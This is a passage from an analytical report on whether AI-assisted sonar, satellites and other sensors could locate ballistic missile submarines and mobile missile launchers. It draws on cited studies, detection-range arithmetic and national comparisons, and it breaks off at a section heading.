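| Detection range | Sweep width | Time for a 95% chance of finding each SSBN | Chance of finding all five in 60 days |
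|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km, no gain | 20 km | 187 days | 9% |
| 20 km, spherical spreading | 40 km | 94 days | 45% |
| 40 km, cylindrical spreading | 80 km | 47 days | 90% |

Such a gain could change the outcome of a long conventional war in which one side was hunting the other's SSBNs, but it would help much less in a surprise attack. To have a 95 percent chance of finding all five SSBNs within a week, the hunters would need a detection range of about 400 km, which would require a gain of 16 decibels under cylindrical spreading or 32 under spherical spreading.

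A gain of 6 decibels is ambitious but not absurd. *Broadband Passive Sonar Track-Before-Detect Using Raw Acoustic Data* (2024) tested a method that follows possible targets through the raw sound before deciding whether any of them is real. In simulation, it detected targets at a signal-to-noise ratio 4 decibels lower than a standard tracker needed. At sea, it raised the detection distance from 250 to 390 metres, about what 4 decibels should give under spherical spreading. The same proportional gain would cut the 187 days to about 120, though a result at a few hundred metres may not carry over to 10 km.

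Acoustic conditions in the ocean vary by much more than that. According to measurements that Stefanick cites, transmission loss east of the Chinese island of Hainan can change by 20 to 30 decibels with a small change in direction. Noise in the deep South China Sea can differ by a factor of 100, or 20 decibels, between winter and summer. A Chinese naval study estimated that an American towed array in the Miyako Strait, near Okinawa, would detect a slow Chinese submarine at 1 to 6 km and a fast one at 3 to 49 km. An SSBN can also cancel the hunter's gain by becoming 6 decibels quieter.

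*From Signals to Evidence* (2026) makes a much larger claim for a system that uses a large language model to detect targets and describe them in structured reports. The system detected all 1,440 targets, at signal-to-noise ratios down to −30 decibels, and produced no false alarms in 288 samples of background. The detections are impressive, but 288 samples are far too few to show that the system could search an ocean, because the true false-alarm rate could still be about 1 percent. That rate produces 10,000 false alarms an hour in the example above. The system also matched only 44 percent of the reference frequencies, the steady tones that help to identify a source.

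### Classification

Once sonar detects something, somebody has to decide whether it is an SSBN, a trawler or a whale. Neural networks are well suited to this task, and much of the recent research is about it. Navies keep their recordings of submarines secret, so the published work relies mostly on recordings of civilian ships.

In *Towards Deployable Underwater Vessel Classification* (2026), a small neural network for classifying vessels scored 99.1 percent on ShipsEar, a standard test set. ShipsEar consists of 90 recordings, all made in north-west Spain in 2012 and 2013 (*Modulation Feature Enhancement with a Multi-Stage Attention Network*, 2026). The near-perfect score made the researchers suspicious of the test, so they moved to DeepShip, a larger Canadian set, and kept each source recording entirely in either the training or the test data. They found that making a network bigger did not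 by itself improve its results on new recordings.

The trouble is that researchers often cut long recordings into short clips and divide the clips at random. The same ship then turns up in both the training and the test data, and the network can score well by recognising that particular ship. Hashemi, Stout and colleagues (2026), in *UniqueShip*, measured the effect on two older Canadian data sets and on a new one with 4,218 ships. The work had funding from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Their best network for the new set gave these accuracies:

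| Data set | Categories | Same ships in training and test | Different ships |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepShip | 4 | 71% | 59% |
| VTUAD | 5 | 89% | 42% |
| UniqueShip | 5 | 83% | 67% |

A score of 67 percent in a five-way choice is far better than guessing, but a navy could hardly rely on it to pick out one submarine among hundreds of ships. The ships were also easy to classify, because each was within 2 km of the hydrophone and had no other ship nearby. Under spherical spreading, a ship's sound would be 14 decibels weaker at 10 km than at 2 km, and an SSBN on patrol is much quieter than a tug. Variety in the training data matters more than quantity. Hashemi and colleagues gained about 2.5 percentage points each time they doubled the number of ships, but only about 1 point from doubling the hours of sound. This makes it harder to train a classifier to recognize SSBNs, since there are so few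 of them to record.

However, a navy that wants to find six particular Chinese submarines may want its network to recognise individual ships. If it has recorded each of them before, the higher scores in the table are more relevant. *ONCship* (Cao, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) tested this directly, using a network to identify which of 50 known ships was in a ten-second clip, with recordings from different voyages at least six hours apart. The network was right 53 percent of the time, against 2 percent for guessing, and the correct ship was among its first five choices nearly 70 percent of the time. Old recordings of an opponent's SSBNs are therefore valuable, at least until a refit changes the machinery.

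Performance in unfamiliar waters is less certain. Cao and colleagues pre-trained one network on 3,905 hours of underwater sound from Canada and another on 5,000 hours of general audio, then fitted a simple classifier to the Spanish recordings in ShipsEar. The Canadian sound gave 62 percent accuracy, less than the 70 percent from general audio, but the two together gave 76 percent. Ships absent from the training data are also difficult to identify. *The Computation of Generalized Embeddings for Underwater Acoustic Target Recognition* (2025) trained on DeepShip recordings up to November 2017 and tested on later ones, where almost 60 percent of the samples came from new ships. Cao and colleagues put that method's accuracy at 58 percent.

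Navies have bigger archives than universities, so these figures do not show how well a secret system would perform. Some details of one naval system, SensorMAX, are public. The US Navy tested this AI system in July 2026 during a large exercise near Hawaii. *US Navy tests AI-powered submarine hunter* (Peck, 2026) reports that helicopters dropped sonobuoys, which are floating sonar sensors, and SensorMAX helped the crews identify what the buoys picked up. When a new sound appeared, operators on the ground labelled it, retrained the model and sent an update to the helicopter over an encrypted link. Lockheed Martin, which makes the system, estimates that retraining takes less than five minutes and that a crew can now monitor eight buoys at once, up from four.

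Fast retraining could matter a good deal because it addresses the problem of unfamiliar sounds. But somebody must first identify the new sound correctly, because a wrong label would spread to every aircraft that received the update. Lockheed Martin's account gives no detection range or false-alarm rate. Twice as many buoys can at best double the area that a crew watches, and a helicopter would struggle to survive near a Russian or Chinese base. Britain is also seeking to upgrade software before hardware. Naval News' *VOYANT Demonstrates Software-Defined Approach to Strengthen ASW Operations* (2026) reports a demonstration for the Ministry of Defence in which new software improved the performance of existing sonars.

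### Localisation and tracking

Passive sonar gives the direction of a sound but usually not its distance. A slow submarine nearby and a faster one farther away can produce the same sequence of bearings. Two sensors in different places can locate the submarine where their bearings cross. A single SSN has to change course and track how the bearing changes, which takes time and may reveal its presence.

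Each detection then becomes a contact report, with an estimated position and an area of uncertainty around it. Tracking software links contacts that could have come from the same submarine. Detection errors start to compound at this stage. Suppose the last good contact is six hours old and the submarine can travel at 10 km an hour. It could now be anywhere within 60 km of that contact, an area of about 11,300 square kilometres. If each new scan produces one false contact per 5,000 square kilometres, an average of more than two will fall inside that area by chance. Each could be a continuation of the track, and each would have more than two false successors of its own, on average, in the next scan. After five scans, one real submarine would have produced nearly 60 candidate tracks.

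With a scan every three hours, the circle would be a quarter of the size and would hold about 0.6 false contacts on average, so most false tracks would soon die out. There is therefore a threshold, which depends on how often the sensors scan and how many false alarms they produce. Real trackers do better than this simple calculation suggests because they discard tracks with implausible turns or speeds. But Stefanick cites theoretical work which found that every tracking system fails beyond some density of false alarms, even with unlimited computing power. More computing therefore can't make up for sensors that produce too many false alarms. AI can help by removing false contacts before they reach the tracker, and a modest improvement matters a great deal if it takes the system below the threshold.

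Combining many sensors is the other way to improve tracking. Weinberg and van der Merwe treat a target as present if at least one sensor in a network reports it. Ten independent sensors that each have a 20 percent chance of detecting a submarine have an 89 percent chance together. False alarms add up in the same way: if each sensor has a 1 percent chance of a false alarm in a given period, the network has a nearly 10 percent chance of one. Mosalli and colleagues therefore give a barrier of sensors one shared allowance of false alarms and let software set the sensitivity of each sensor. In a simulated deep-water case, redistributing the allowance raised the strength of the barrier by 14.9 percent with the same number of sensors and false alarms. On their measure, an improvement of that size would take a barrier from catching 86 percent of intruders on the least protected route to catching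 about 90 percent. Systems can also combine different kinds of data. According to Peck, Chinese media claimed in 2025 that researchers had built an AI system that combines sonobuoy signals with water temperature and salinity.

Communication limits how well data from different sensors can be fused. A sensor that sends only short contact reports needs very little capacity, but it discards faint signals that would have been useful when combined with those from neighbouring sensors. Track-before-detect methods keep those signals and work better in heavy noise, but they require moving far more data. A seabed cable to the shore can carry that data, but a hunter hiding in hostile waters risks discovery by sending it, and an enemy can jam or cut the links.

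### Trailing and underwater drones

A hunter can avoid having to search for an SSBN by following it from the moment it leaves port, as American SSNs often did in the Cold War. This is the most practical method for a state that wants to be able to strike at any time. The hunter must be quieter than the SSBN and able to move faster without being heard, because following a submarine on bearings alone requires constant manoeuvring. Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain the large advantage in quietness it once had over Soviet submarines. Better software could help an SSN hold a faint contact for longer, but it would not make the SSN quieter.

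Drones might hunt submarines more cheaply. *Unmanned Underwater Vehicle (UUV) Systems for Submarine Detection*, a primer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, makes the optimistic case. A drone can use active sonar, which sends out pulses and listens for the echoes, without endangering a crew, and a swarm could keep watching after losing some drones. But a submarine can detect active sonar from much farther away than the sonar can detect the submarine, so a drone that transmits gives its target time to move away.

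Drones also have limited energy. Stefanick cites a Chinese calculation that a large American drone with an improved power source could travel 2,780 km at 9.3 km an hour, which would take about 12 days, but only 560 km at twice that speed. An SSBN can stay at sea for months, so drones would have to follow it in relays, each time with a fresh drone within signalling range of the one running out of power. Even a 10 km range would require a loud signal. At that range, a patrol area of 10 million square kilometres would need a drone in every 10 km by 10 km square, or about 100,000 drones, not counting those under repair or in transit. A longer-lasting battery would not change that number, which depends on how far the drones can communicate quietly.

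That calculation applies to trailing across an open ocean. Searching a smaller sea is less hopeless for drones. If each drone can detect an SSBN at 1 km and travels at 9.3 km an hour, it sweeps about 19 square kilometres an hour, so roughly 110 drones would sweep as fast as the ten SSNs in the earlier example. Over 187 days, each drone would need its battery or fuel replaced about 15 times, even if it spent no time travelling to and from the search area. A rich navy could perhaps afford 1,600 drone voyages, but making them undetected through defended waters would be much harder. A drone that found something would also have to report it.

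Actual programmes are far from such numbers. In *Underwater arms race puts US naval supremacy at risk* (O'Connor, 2026), Bruce Jones of the Brookings Institution says that the United States has no major operational programme for large underwater drones. The biggest American project, Boeing's Orca, is about five years late. China paraded two very large drones in September 2025, but Jones says that outsiders cannot tell whether they are in service. Navies are also learning to hunt drones. TechRadar's *This company wants to stop underwater drones and even submarines* describes a 2026 US Navy exercise in which a company paired a passive array with an active sonobuoy to detect them.

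### Why the defender may gain more at home

Russia and China keep most of their SSBNs in bastions, home waters they defend so that the submarines can patrol safely. There the defender also hunts for the SSNs that have come after its SSBNs. The two searches run at the same time, and both follow the random search formula. If the defender's sensors find an SSN at three times the rate at which the SSN finds SSBNs, the chance that the SSN is found first is 3 ÷ (3 + 1), or 75 percent. The defender can raise its detection rate by laying more sensors. An SSBN that might have a follower can also deliberately sail over a line of sensors to draw the follower into range.

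AI adds to the defender's advantage because fixed sensors supply the kind of data needed to train neural networks. They record the same stretch of sea in every season, and the defender can label the recordings because it knows where its own ships were. The measured effect is small so far. When Cao and colleagues added training data from the same hydrophones that the test used, one network's accuracy rose from 65.6 to 68.2 percent, while data from other hydrophones raised it only to 66.0. Results varied by several points from run to run, so this is weak evidence. The defender has larger practical advantages, since it can use active sonar freely, bring the data ashore by cable, recharge its drones nearby and send aircraft to check a contact. Stefanick concludes that over the next 20 years, sensing technology will probably improve the protection of SSBNs faster than it increases the threat to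 them.

The argument is weaker where the attacker has fixed sensors of its own. The United States and Japan have them near the exits from China's coastal seas, where a Chinese SSBN has to pass them to reach the open Pacific. AI can learn from these sensors' recordings just as well. A bastion also protects its SSBNs only as long as its sensors, cables and aircraft survive, and these would be obvious targets in a conventional war.

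American, British and French SSBNs depend on distance instead. If a British SSBN might be anywhere in 10 million square kilometres of the Atlantic, ten hunters with a 10 km detection range would need 625 days for a 95 percent chance of finding it. With a gain of 6 decibels, they would still need 312 days if sound spreads spherically, or 156 if it spreads cylindrically. Satellites or quantum sensors that covered the whole ocean would shorten the search, if they worked. With sonar alone, the best place to catch such a submarine is just outside its port, where the search area is small and the hunters know it must pass.

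## Will the oceans become transparent, and for whose submarines?

Even with better software, searching an ocean with sonar would take months. Finding every ballistic missile submarine (SSBN) at once would require sensors that cover the whole sea. Analysts call the result ocean transparency, a hypothetical state in which navies could reliably locate submerged submarines over large areas. In one forecast it arrives in the 2030s, in another by the 2050s, and in a third it remains highly unlikely for decades.

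### How the forecasters reach their dates

The earliest date comes from David Stupples, a professor of electronic engineering at City St George's, University of London, who wrote in a 2025 article that by the 2030s the oceans "may become as transparent to sensors as the skies became to radar". In his account, satellites would detect ripples on the surface, magnetic sensors on drones would detect steel hulls, and internet cables would detect sound, because passing sound slightly strains the optical fibre inside them. AI would combine these signals and predict where a submarine was heading.

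Merging sensors reduces false alarms. If each of two sensors wrongly flags one square of sea in a thousand, and their errors are independent, both will wrongly flag the same square only once in a million. But if each detects a real submarine one time in ten, both will detect it only one time in a hundred. Software can't make up for sensors that barely receive a signal, so the forecast depends on how well each sensor works alone, which the article doesn't calculate. Its main example of demonstrated performance is Sea Hunter, an uncrewed American vessel that can follow a diesel-electric submarine for extended periods, and Stupples concedes that the larger vision "remains technically ambitious".

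Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues (2020), in *Transparent Oceans?*, offer something more formal. They find that the oceans are likely to become transparent by the 2050s, and that submarine designers may be unable to prevent it. Their method was structured expert judgement, built up from a workshop in May 2019:

1. They posed one main question, whether the oceans will become transparent, and ten others that bear on it, such as whether batteries and underwater communication will improve enough. Each possible answer started at 50 percent.
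2. They judged how strongly each advance would promote the next. Fields with rapid recent progress usually got 90 percent and fields with steady progress 75 percent.
3. They drew opinions from 16 publications and weighted each by its reliability.
4. A program called Intelfuze, written for intelligence analysts, combined all of this into one probability.

The answer was 80 percent. It fell to 71 percent if the searching state gained nothing from favourable geography, and rose to 88 percent if submarines got no better at hiding.

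The inputs largely determine these results. Bradbury and colleagues set 23 of the 26 opinions about progress in detection and the technologies behind it at 90 percent, and none below 65. A single think-tank report by the naval analyst Bryan Clark supplied eight of the study's 29 opinions. One of the papers behind the 90 percent rating for new sensors is a study of shark DNA in seawater, which is only distantly related to detecting submarines. Better hiding hardly changes the answer because it enters the final step as one influence of 75 percent, against two of 90 percent in favour of transparency.

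The model also treats each advance as making the oceans more transparent by itself, while a working network would probably need most of them together. If sensors, drones, batteries, communication and integration each had an independent 90 percent chance of becoming good enough, the chance of all five succeeding would be 59 percent. At 75 percent each, it would be 24 percent. The study uses "transparent" to mean that sensors may detect large objects in the water, which is much less than tracking every SSBN at once.

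Bradbury and colleagues publish every input, so readers can dispute any of them. In an earlier report from the same Australian research project, the naval historian Norman Friedman concluded that SSBNs would probably become less vulnerable.

Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, works from physics instead and concludes that a threat to SSBNs is highly unlikely to appear in the coming decades. In a talk on the research, Sanchez described rough calculations for each candidate technology. Quantum sensors and advanced acoustic sensors fail because they don't address what currently limits detection. If the noise of the sea already drowns out a submarine, a more sensitive hydrophone picks up more of both. Satellites and lasers would need advances far beyond anything that now looks plausible. Only AI processing of passive sonar offers a real gain, and the published results suggest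 it will be gradual.

Brookings' *AI below the waterline* (2026), by Bruce Jones and David Victor, reaches a similar view by considering communication. A transparent ocean needs thousands of devices that share what they detect. According to the news digest *Media Monitor* (2026), the report argues that underwater physics sharply limits such networks, so stealth will matter more than connectivity. Radio and light travel at most about 100 metres through seawater, according to Gilli and colleagues in *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024), so submerged devices have to communicate by sound, which travels at about 1,500 metres a second. A message takes 20 seconds to cross 30 km, and the target submarine may hear it. A drone can surface and use a satellite, but then it stops listening at depth.

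### Radar, lasers and magnetic sensors

A moving submarine pushes water aside, and some of that motion reaches the surface. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which forms images from a moving platform by day or night and through cloud, could in principle detect the traces from orbit. The most familiar trace is the Kelvin wake, the V of waves behind a ship. For a submarine at depth d and speed v, depth shrinks the longest waves in that pattern by a factor of roughly

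exp(−gd/v²)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. At 37 km an hour and a depth of 50 metres, about 1 percent of the wave height is left. At 100 metres it is a hundredth of 1 percent. At 10 km an hour, a more likely speed for an SSBN on patrol, there is effectively nothing left at either depth.

A submarine also creates internal waves along the boundaries between layers of water, and these can roughen or smooth the surface above. But internal waves occur naturally too, and software that searches radar images has to distinguish them from a submarine's. Suppose a satellite covers 3 million square kilometres on each pass, and the software divides that area into squares of one square kilometre and wrongly flags only one in 10,000. Each pass would produce 300 false contacts in an area with perhaps five submarines, and a hunter would have to check them before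 the submarines moved on. AI might considerably reduce the number of false contacts, provided that the submarine's wake leaves some trace in the image.

Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their reflections. It could show the hull itself, which would be hard to confuse with a wave. Bradbury and colleagues mention a Chinese project that aims to find submarines as deep as 500 metres with lidar on satellites. But each metre of water absorbs a fixed share of the light, and the pulse has to travel down and back. If clear water removes 3 percent of the light per metre, about one part in 440 survives the round trip to 100 metres. The share that survives the round trip to 500 metres is nearly 40 billion times smaller. Cloud also blocks the beam, and whales and shoals of fish reflect it. A submarine could escape most lidar by going deeper, so the 500-metre figure is best read as a goal.

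Magnetic sensors look for the distortion that a steel hull causes in the Earth's magnetic field. Water hardly weakens this signal, but distance does, because the field falls with the cube of the distance. Coy (2025), in *Assessing Quantum Magnetometry as an Emerging Detection Modality for Strategic Anti-Submarine Warfare*, a bachelor's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gives the maximum range as

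d = (μm/2πB)^(1/3)

where μ is the magnetic permeability of the surroundings, m is the submarine's magnetic strength and B is the weakest field that the sensor can pick out. A sensor ten times as sensitive therefore reaches only 2.15 times as far.

For a new American SSBN, the magnetic moment m is around a million ampere square metres. With a sensor as sensitive as those hospitals use to measure the brain's faint magnetic fields, the formula gives a detection range of about 12.6 km, which Coy rounds to 10. But a study of an airborne sensor found random background fluctuations about 100 times larger than the field in that calculation, even after noise suppression. If those fluctuations set the limit, the range drops to 2.7 km. The Canadian manufacturer CAE claims a range of 1.2 km for a quantum detector that navies already use.

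Stupples suggests that quantum sensors could in theory detect a hull tens of kilometres away. At 20 km, the submarine's magnetic field would be about 400 times weaker than the remaining noise in that study. AI could help most by learning to recognise and subtract the magnetic noise from rocks, currents and the aircraft itself, but even perfect noise removal would only restore the range to about 10 km. The submarine's crew can also weaken the signal by demagnetising the hull more often, choosing a better heading, or cancelling part of the field with electric coils.

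Coy cites an estimate that watching the oceans would take about a million floating sensors, each with a 10 km range. That many would cover nearly the whole world ocean. A patrol area of 3 million square kilometres would need only about 9,500, which is expensive but imaginable, or about 130,000 if noise cut the range to 2.7 km. The sensors would also drift and break, and the other side would easily notice them. China has also claimed a drone-mounted quantum sensor and a method of tracking the magnetic trace of a wake. 19FortyFive, a defence news site, describes both as emerging and unproven.

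### Faster research

These limits hold for known technology, but AI may speed up research. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju et al., 2026), a paper from OpenAI, asks what would follow if by 2030 AI made undersea sensing progress ten times as fast. At that pace, before the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class SSBNs made its first patrol, sensing would be fifty years beyond what planners could have expected for the end of that boat's life.

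This thought experiment is not evidence that sensing will advance so quickly, but it exposes a weak point in the sceptical case. Faster research won't change how water absorbs light or how quickly a magnetic field fades with distance. It could make batteries last longer and sensors much cheaper, and the main difficulties with the 9,500 floating sensors are cost and upkeep. The conclusion that nothing will threaten SSBNs for decades is therefore safer for lidar than for large numbers of cheap devices. According to a Hoover Institution study, drones, quantum sensors and seabed sensors might transform submarine operations in the late 2030s and 2040s, although all of them face substantial obstacles.

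Submarine designers would have the same AI, but they may have less left to gain from it. Gilli and colleagues report a general belief that designers have already used most of the main ways to make a submarine quieter. Gilli and colleagues are just as doubtful that passive sonar can get much better at detecting the quietest submarines at long range.

### Detection in a warmer sea

Most forecasts assume that the ocean will stay the same. Gilli and colleagues simulated how sound would travel through it at the end of this century, using temperatures and salinity projected by a climate model under very high emissions. They then calculated how far away a passive sonar could detect a submarine, allowing for a transmission loss of up to 80 decibels.

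| Area and depth of the submarine | Range in 1970–1999 | Range in 2070–2099 |
|---|---|---|
| Near the Bay of Biscay, 100 m | About 10 km | Almost 100 km |
| Near the Bay of Biscay, 200 m | 60 km | Under 20 km |
| Near the Bay of Biscay, 300 m | 35 km | Under 20 km |
| Greenland Sea, 300 m | 60 km | Just over 20 km |
| Philippine Sea, typical case | 10 km | 7 km |
| Sea of Japan, 100 m, with the sonar at a similar depth | 10 km | About 45 km |

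Under the simple spherical spreading of the previous section, a loss of 80 decibels corresponds to 10 km. Some of these ranges are much longer because layers of water can channel sound. Warming changes the layers, which can help either the submarine or those searching for it. A captain would normally choose the depth that is hardest to search, which favours the submarine. In the Greenland Sea, a fall in detection range from 60 to 20 km would triple the search time. Near the Bay of Biscay, however, a submarine that came up to communicate would be far easier to hear than now. The simulation showed no significant change in the South China Sea.

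The results assume a worst-case climate scenario and constant noise and technology. They also describe a period decades after the dates in the forecasts. For the 2030s, they are mainly evidence of how much detection depends on local water conditions, which a navy can map but not change.

### Whose submarines are easiest to find

Open sources collected by Gilli and colleagues put American nuclear submarines of the 2010s at about 95 decibels, Russian ones at about 110 and Chinese ones at 110 to 120. The figures may be inaccurate, but the gaps are large. Under spherical spreading, a sonar that could detect the American submarine at 2 km would detect the Russian one at about 11 km and the Chinese one at about 11 to 36 km. An improvement in sonar software that put a Chinese SSBN at serious risk of detection would therefore leave an American one well hidden in the same conditions.

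| State | Reported noise of nuclear submarines | SSBNs | Where they hide | Where a hunter has the best chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | About 95 decibels | 14 | Open Pacific and Atlantic | Outside its two SSBN bases |
| Russia | About 110 decibels | 13 | Mostly bastions | Inside the bastions, at great risk |
| China | 110–120 decibels | 6 | Mostly coastal seas | Straits that lead to the Pacific |
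| Britain | No comparable figure | 4 | Atlantic | Outside its one SSBN base |
| France | No comparable figure | 4 | Atlantic | Outside its one SSBN base |

Missile range gives the United States another advantage. The Trident II missile can fly about 12,000 km, and Coy points out that a circle of that radius around Beijing covers most of the Pacific and Indian Oceans, the Mediterranean and part of the Atlantic. An American SSBN can therefore threaten China from waters where China has few sensors.

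Fleet size also affects the odds of finding every boat. An attacker with a 90 percent chance of finding any one SSBN at sea would find all of eight American boats on patrol 43 percent of the time, all of three Chinese boats 73 percent of the time, and Britain's single boat 90 percent of the time. A British boat has far more room to hide than a Chinese one, but Britain has no land-based missiles to fall back on. India also has a small fleet, but outsiders know too little about how quiet its boats are to estimate the odds of finding them.

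For a long time, straits and other chokepoints seem more likely to gain importance than to lose it, although Bradbury and colleagues expect the opposite as the whole ocean becomes transparent. With a detection range of 10 km, a line of 50 sensors can cover a strait 1,000 km wide, while a patrol area of 3 million square kilometres needs about 9,500. Navies can therefore afford to monitor straits long before they can monitor the open sea, and the first submarines exposed will be those that have to pass through a strait.

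Active sonar could reduce the American advantage in quietness, because even a silent submarine reflects sonar pulses. Clark and Walton of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, expect new long-range active sonars to make American submarines rely more on jamming and deception. The problem is most pressing for SSNs that have to enter a rival's defended waters. An SSBN in the middle of the Pacific can stay far from such sonars unless the rival brings them there.

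### What China and Britain are building

China is working on the largest known project to make part of an ocean transparent. Graham and Singer, in *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent*, describe a plan for five layers of sensors, from the seabed to space, across the western Pacific. According to testimony at a hearing of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (2026), which advises Congress, China is investing in seabed sensors, underwater drones and ocean mapping. In *Testimony Prepared for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz (2026) called China's wider build-up arguably the most consequential expansion of undersea military power since the Cold War and said its purpose is to undermine American superiority.

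That is good evidence of investment and intent, but much weaker evidence of what the network can detect. The best public demonstration came in August 2025, when Chinese and Russian forces shared ocean data and tracks in real time during exercises near Vladivostok. Graham and Singer treat this as an early sign of an automated "kill web". Sharing tracks shows that the links worked in that exercise, but not that the network can find a submarine in the first place. The claim that submarines would have nowhere to hide comes from Chinese state media.

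The South China Morning Post reported a more exact claim by a team at the China Helicopter Research and Development Institute, which found that an AI system could cut a submarine's chance of escape to 5 percent. Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, replied that this would require many layers of connected active and passive sensors and presumably a lot of data on the target's signature, according to Asia Times. China could perhaps build such a sensor network near its own coast, but the signature data would be harder to get because it seldom has the chance to record American SSBNs. Even if the 5 percent figure held in every ocean, an attack on eight SSBNs would leave a one-in-three chance that at least one escaped.

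For now the Chinese network mainly threatens American and allied SSNs that approach China, so its most important effect on the nuclear balance may be to protect China's own noisy SSBNs.

Britain's version is smaller and newer. In November 2026 the Ministry of Defence announced Atlantic Net, a £90 million project due to start operating in 2027. *UK Launches 'Atlantic Net' to Track Russian Submarines and Protect Undersea Cables* (Schuler, 2026) reports that the company Ocean Infinity will help run a network of underwater sensors and uncrewed vessels, with AI to analyse the data. The network is meant to give British warships and SSNs earlier warning of hostile submarines, and to protect seabed cables. It is the first operational phase of a larger programme, Atlantic Bastion, whose stated aims include helping to protect Britain's nuclear deterrent. The announcement gives no detection range, false-alarm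 rate or trial result.

Covering 10 million square kilometres of the Atlantic with sensors that have a 10 km range would take about 32,000 of them. The £90 million budget would allow roughly £2,800 per sensor, including the cost of vessels and staff. That budget is much better suited to a line of sensors across the gaps between Greenland, Iceland and Scotland, roughly 1,000 km in all. Such a line could warn of Russian SSNs on their way to hunt a British SSBN. It would detect few Russian SSBNs, because most of them stay in their bastions and never need to cross it.

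## Can AI find and follow mobile missiles on land?

Light and radar pass easily through air, so a missile launcher on land has less natural cover than a submarine. It survives by moving, hiding and looking like other heavy trucks. To destroy it, an attacker has to complete five steps:

1. Collection: taking an image of the launcher or intercepting its radio signals.
2. Recognition: deciding that the object is a launcher and not some other truck.
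3. Fusion: combining reports from different sensors.
4. Tracking: following the launcher from one report to the next.
5. Strike: hitting it before it has moved too far.

AI can help most with recognition, fusion and tracking. Collection depends mainly on how many satellites and drones the attacker has, and the strike depends on how fast its weapons arrive.

### How launchers hide

Most countries with mobile missiles keep them in hardened shelters in peacetime and plan to send some out during a conflict, according to Lieber and Press (2017). Launchers for long-range missiles are unwieldy. *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (Long and Green, 2015) describes the Soviet SS-25, which entered service in 1985 and weighed more than 100 tons, so it could use only certain roads. Such a launcher usually travels with a command vehicle, a support vehicle with a field kitchen, a fuel tanker and at least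 one security vehicle. The crews talk by radio and probably report their position to headquarters from time to time.

China seems to plan to send its launchers from their bases to remote protective sites in a crisis. The launchers would be exposed on the way, and also once there if an attacker already knew where the sites were. Lieber and Press call concealment a "fail deadly" strategy because, if a rival finds a way to locate the launchers, the whole force may become vulnerable almost overnight, and its owner may not find out.

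### What earlier hunts achieved

In July 1985 a presidential directive ordered an urgent American programme to attack Soviet mobile missiles. According to an official history cited by Long and Green, the programme had to be able to destroy at least 50 to 75 percent of the force. Even at 75 percent, a quarter of the missiles would have survived, so the goal was damage limitation, well short of a disarming strike.

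The main tool was radio interception. Analysts can work out where a signal came from if several receivers pick it up, but satellites alone could narrow this down only to an area several kilometres across. Reading the messages could locate a launcher much more precisely. Over years of watching, analysts could match the location names that crews used to particular places. If a crew then reported that it was at "Location XYZ", they would know exactly which clearing the launcher was in.

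How well this worked is still secret. Censors removed both pages on the effort against mobile missiles from the official history. The most specific evidence is a Russian officer's remark, based on Western press reports, that the United States had located missile trains by intercepting their coded radio traffic. Long and Green make a good case that Soviet launchers were easier to find than outside analysts believed, but their evidence can't show what share of those launchers the United States could have found on a given day.

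Sceptics usually point to the 1991 Gulf War. American-led forces made about 1,500 air strikes against Iraq's mobile Scud missile launchers over 43 days. Aircrews reported destroying about 80 launchers, and special forces claimed about 20 more. The official Gulf War Air Power Survey could not confirm that aircraft had destroyed any launchers (Loss 2019, *Artificial Intelligence, the Final Piece to the Counterforce Puzzle?*). Most of what the aircraft hit seems to have been decoys or ordinary vehicles, such as tanker trucks that looked just like launchers on heat sensors and radar.

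Long and Green give five reasons why the Scud hunt is a poor guide to a nuclear one:

- The United States had not mapped the Scuds' launch sites and hiding places before the war.
- Iraqi commanders sent orders by landline or courier, which left few radio signals to intercept.
- The attackers used conventional bombs, which have to land much closer than a nuclear warhead.
- A Scud weighs less than half as much as an SS-25 and is easier to hide.
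- The Scuds carried conventional warheads and could not reach the United States, so American commanders took few risks to find them.

The lack of preparation and the choice of weapon are strong reasons to expect a better result next time. The point about landlines is weaker, because a nuclear state that learns its radio signals reveal its missiles' locations can use landlines, as Iraq did. Its orders would then be slower and its missiles less free to move, and it might have to let local commanders decide when to fire. American planners prepared much better for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when 15 intelligence agencies and commands mapped likely launch areas and the roads between them. No Scuds appeared, so we don't know whether the preparation would have worked.

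### Lieber and Press's model of North Korea

Lieber and Press tried to measure how much sensors have improved since then, using the example of an American-led operation against a small force of North Korean mobile missiles. They made a digital map of the country's roads, used terrain software to work out which stretches a satellite could see from each position, and counted how often satellites would pass close enough.

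Satellites search for mobile missiles mainly with synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which works at night and through cloud. Cameras are much less dependable because they need daylight and clear skies. *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024) estimates that the two coincide for only about 30 percent of all hours over land. Ordinary SAR images show stationary objects, while moving-target radar detects vehicles by the frequency shift their motion causes in the echo. One Canadian satellite detected cars moving at only 8 km an hour. When a launcher stops, moving-target radar no longer detects it, and the satellite has to find it again in an ordinary SAR image.

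| Sensors in the model | Share of North Korean roads visible | How often |
|---|---|---|
| 20 military and intelligence radar satellites | 90% on average | As little as 24 minutes between passes |
| 4 drones flying 80 km outside the border | 54% | Continuously |
| The same drones plus 4 stealthy ones inside North Korea | About 97% | Continuously |

The 24-minute figure holds only if the United States and its allies share their satellites' data during a war. A launcher crew could try to dash from one shelter to the next between passes, but it would need to know the satellites' orbits precisely and would have little room for error.

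Road coverage can overstate the chance of seeing a launcher, because North Korean crews would choose the hidden roads if they knew which roads were hidden. Lieber and Press reply that this would push the launchers into ever smaller areas, where stealthy drones and ground sensors could concentrate. They are probably right about a force that has to keep moving, but a launcher that stays underground until it fires may never appear on a road.

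Even if launchers used the roads at random, 97 percent coverage would give only a 74 percent chance of seeing all the launchers in a group of ten at once. For 100 launchers, the chance would be about 5 percent. North Korea has over 100 launchers for one type of medium-range missile alone.

Loss objects that the model assumes the attacker recognises every launcher in view. The satellites can show that a moving object is about the size of a truck, but a person or program still has to work out which trucks carry missiles.

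### Picking launchers out of the traffic

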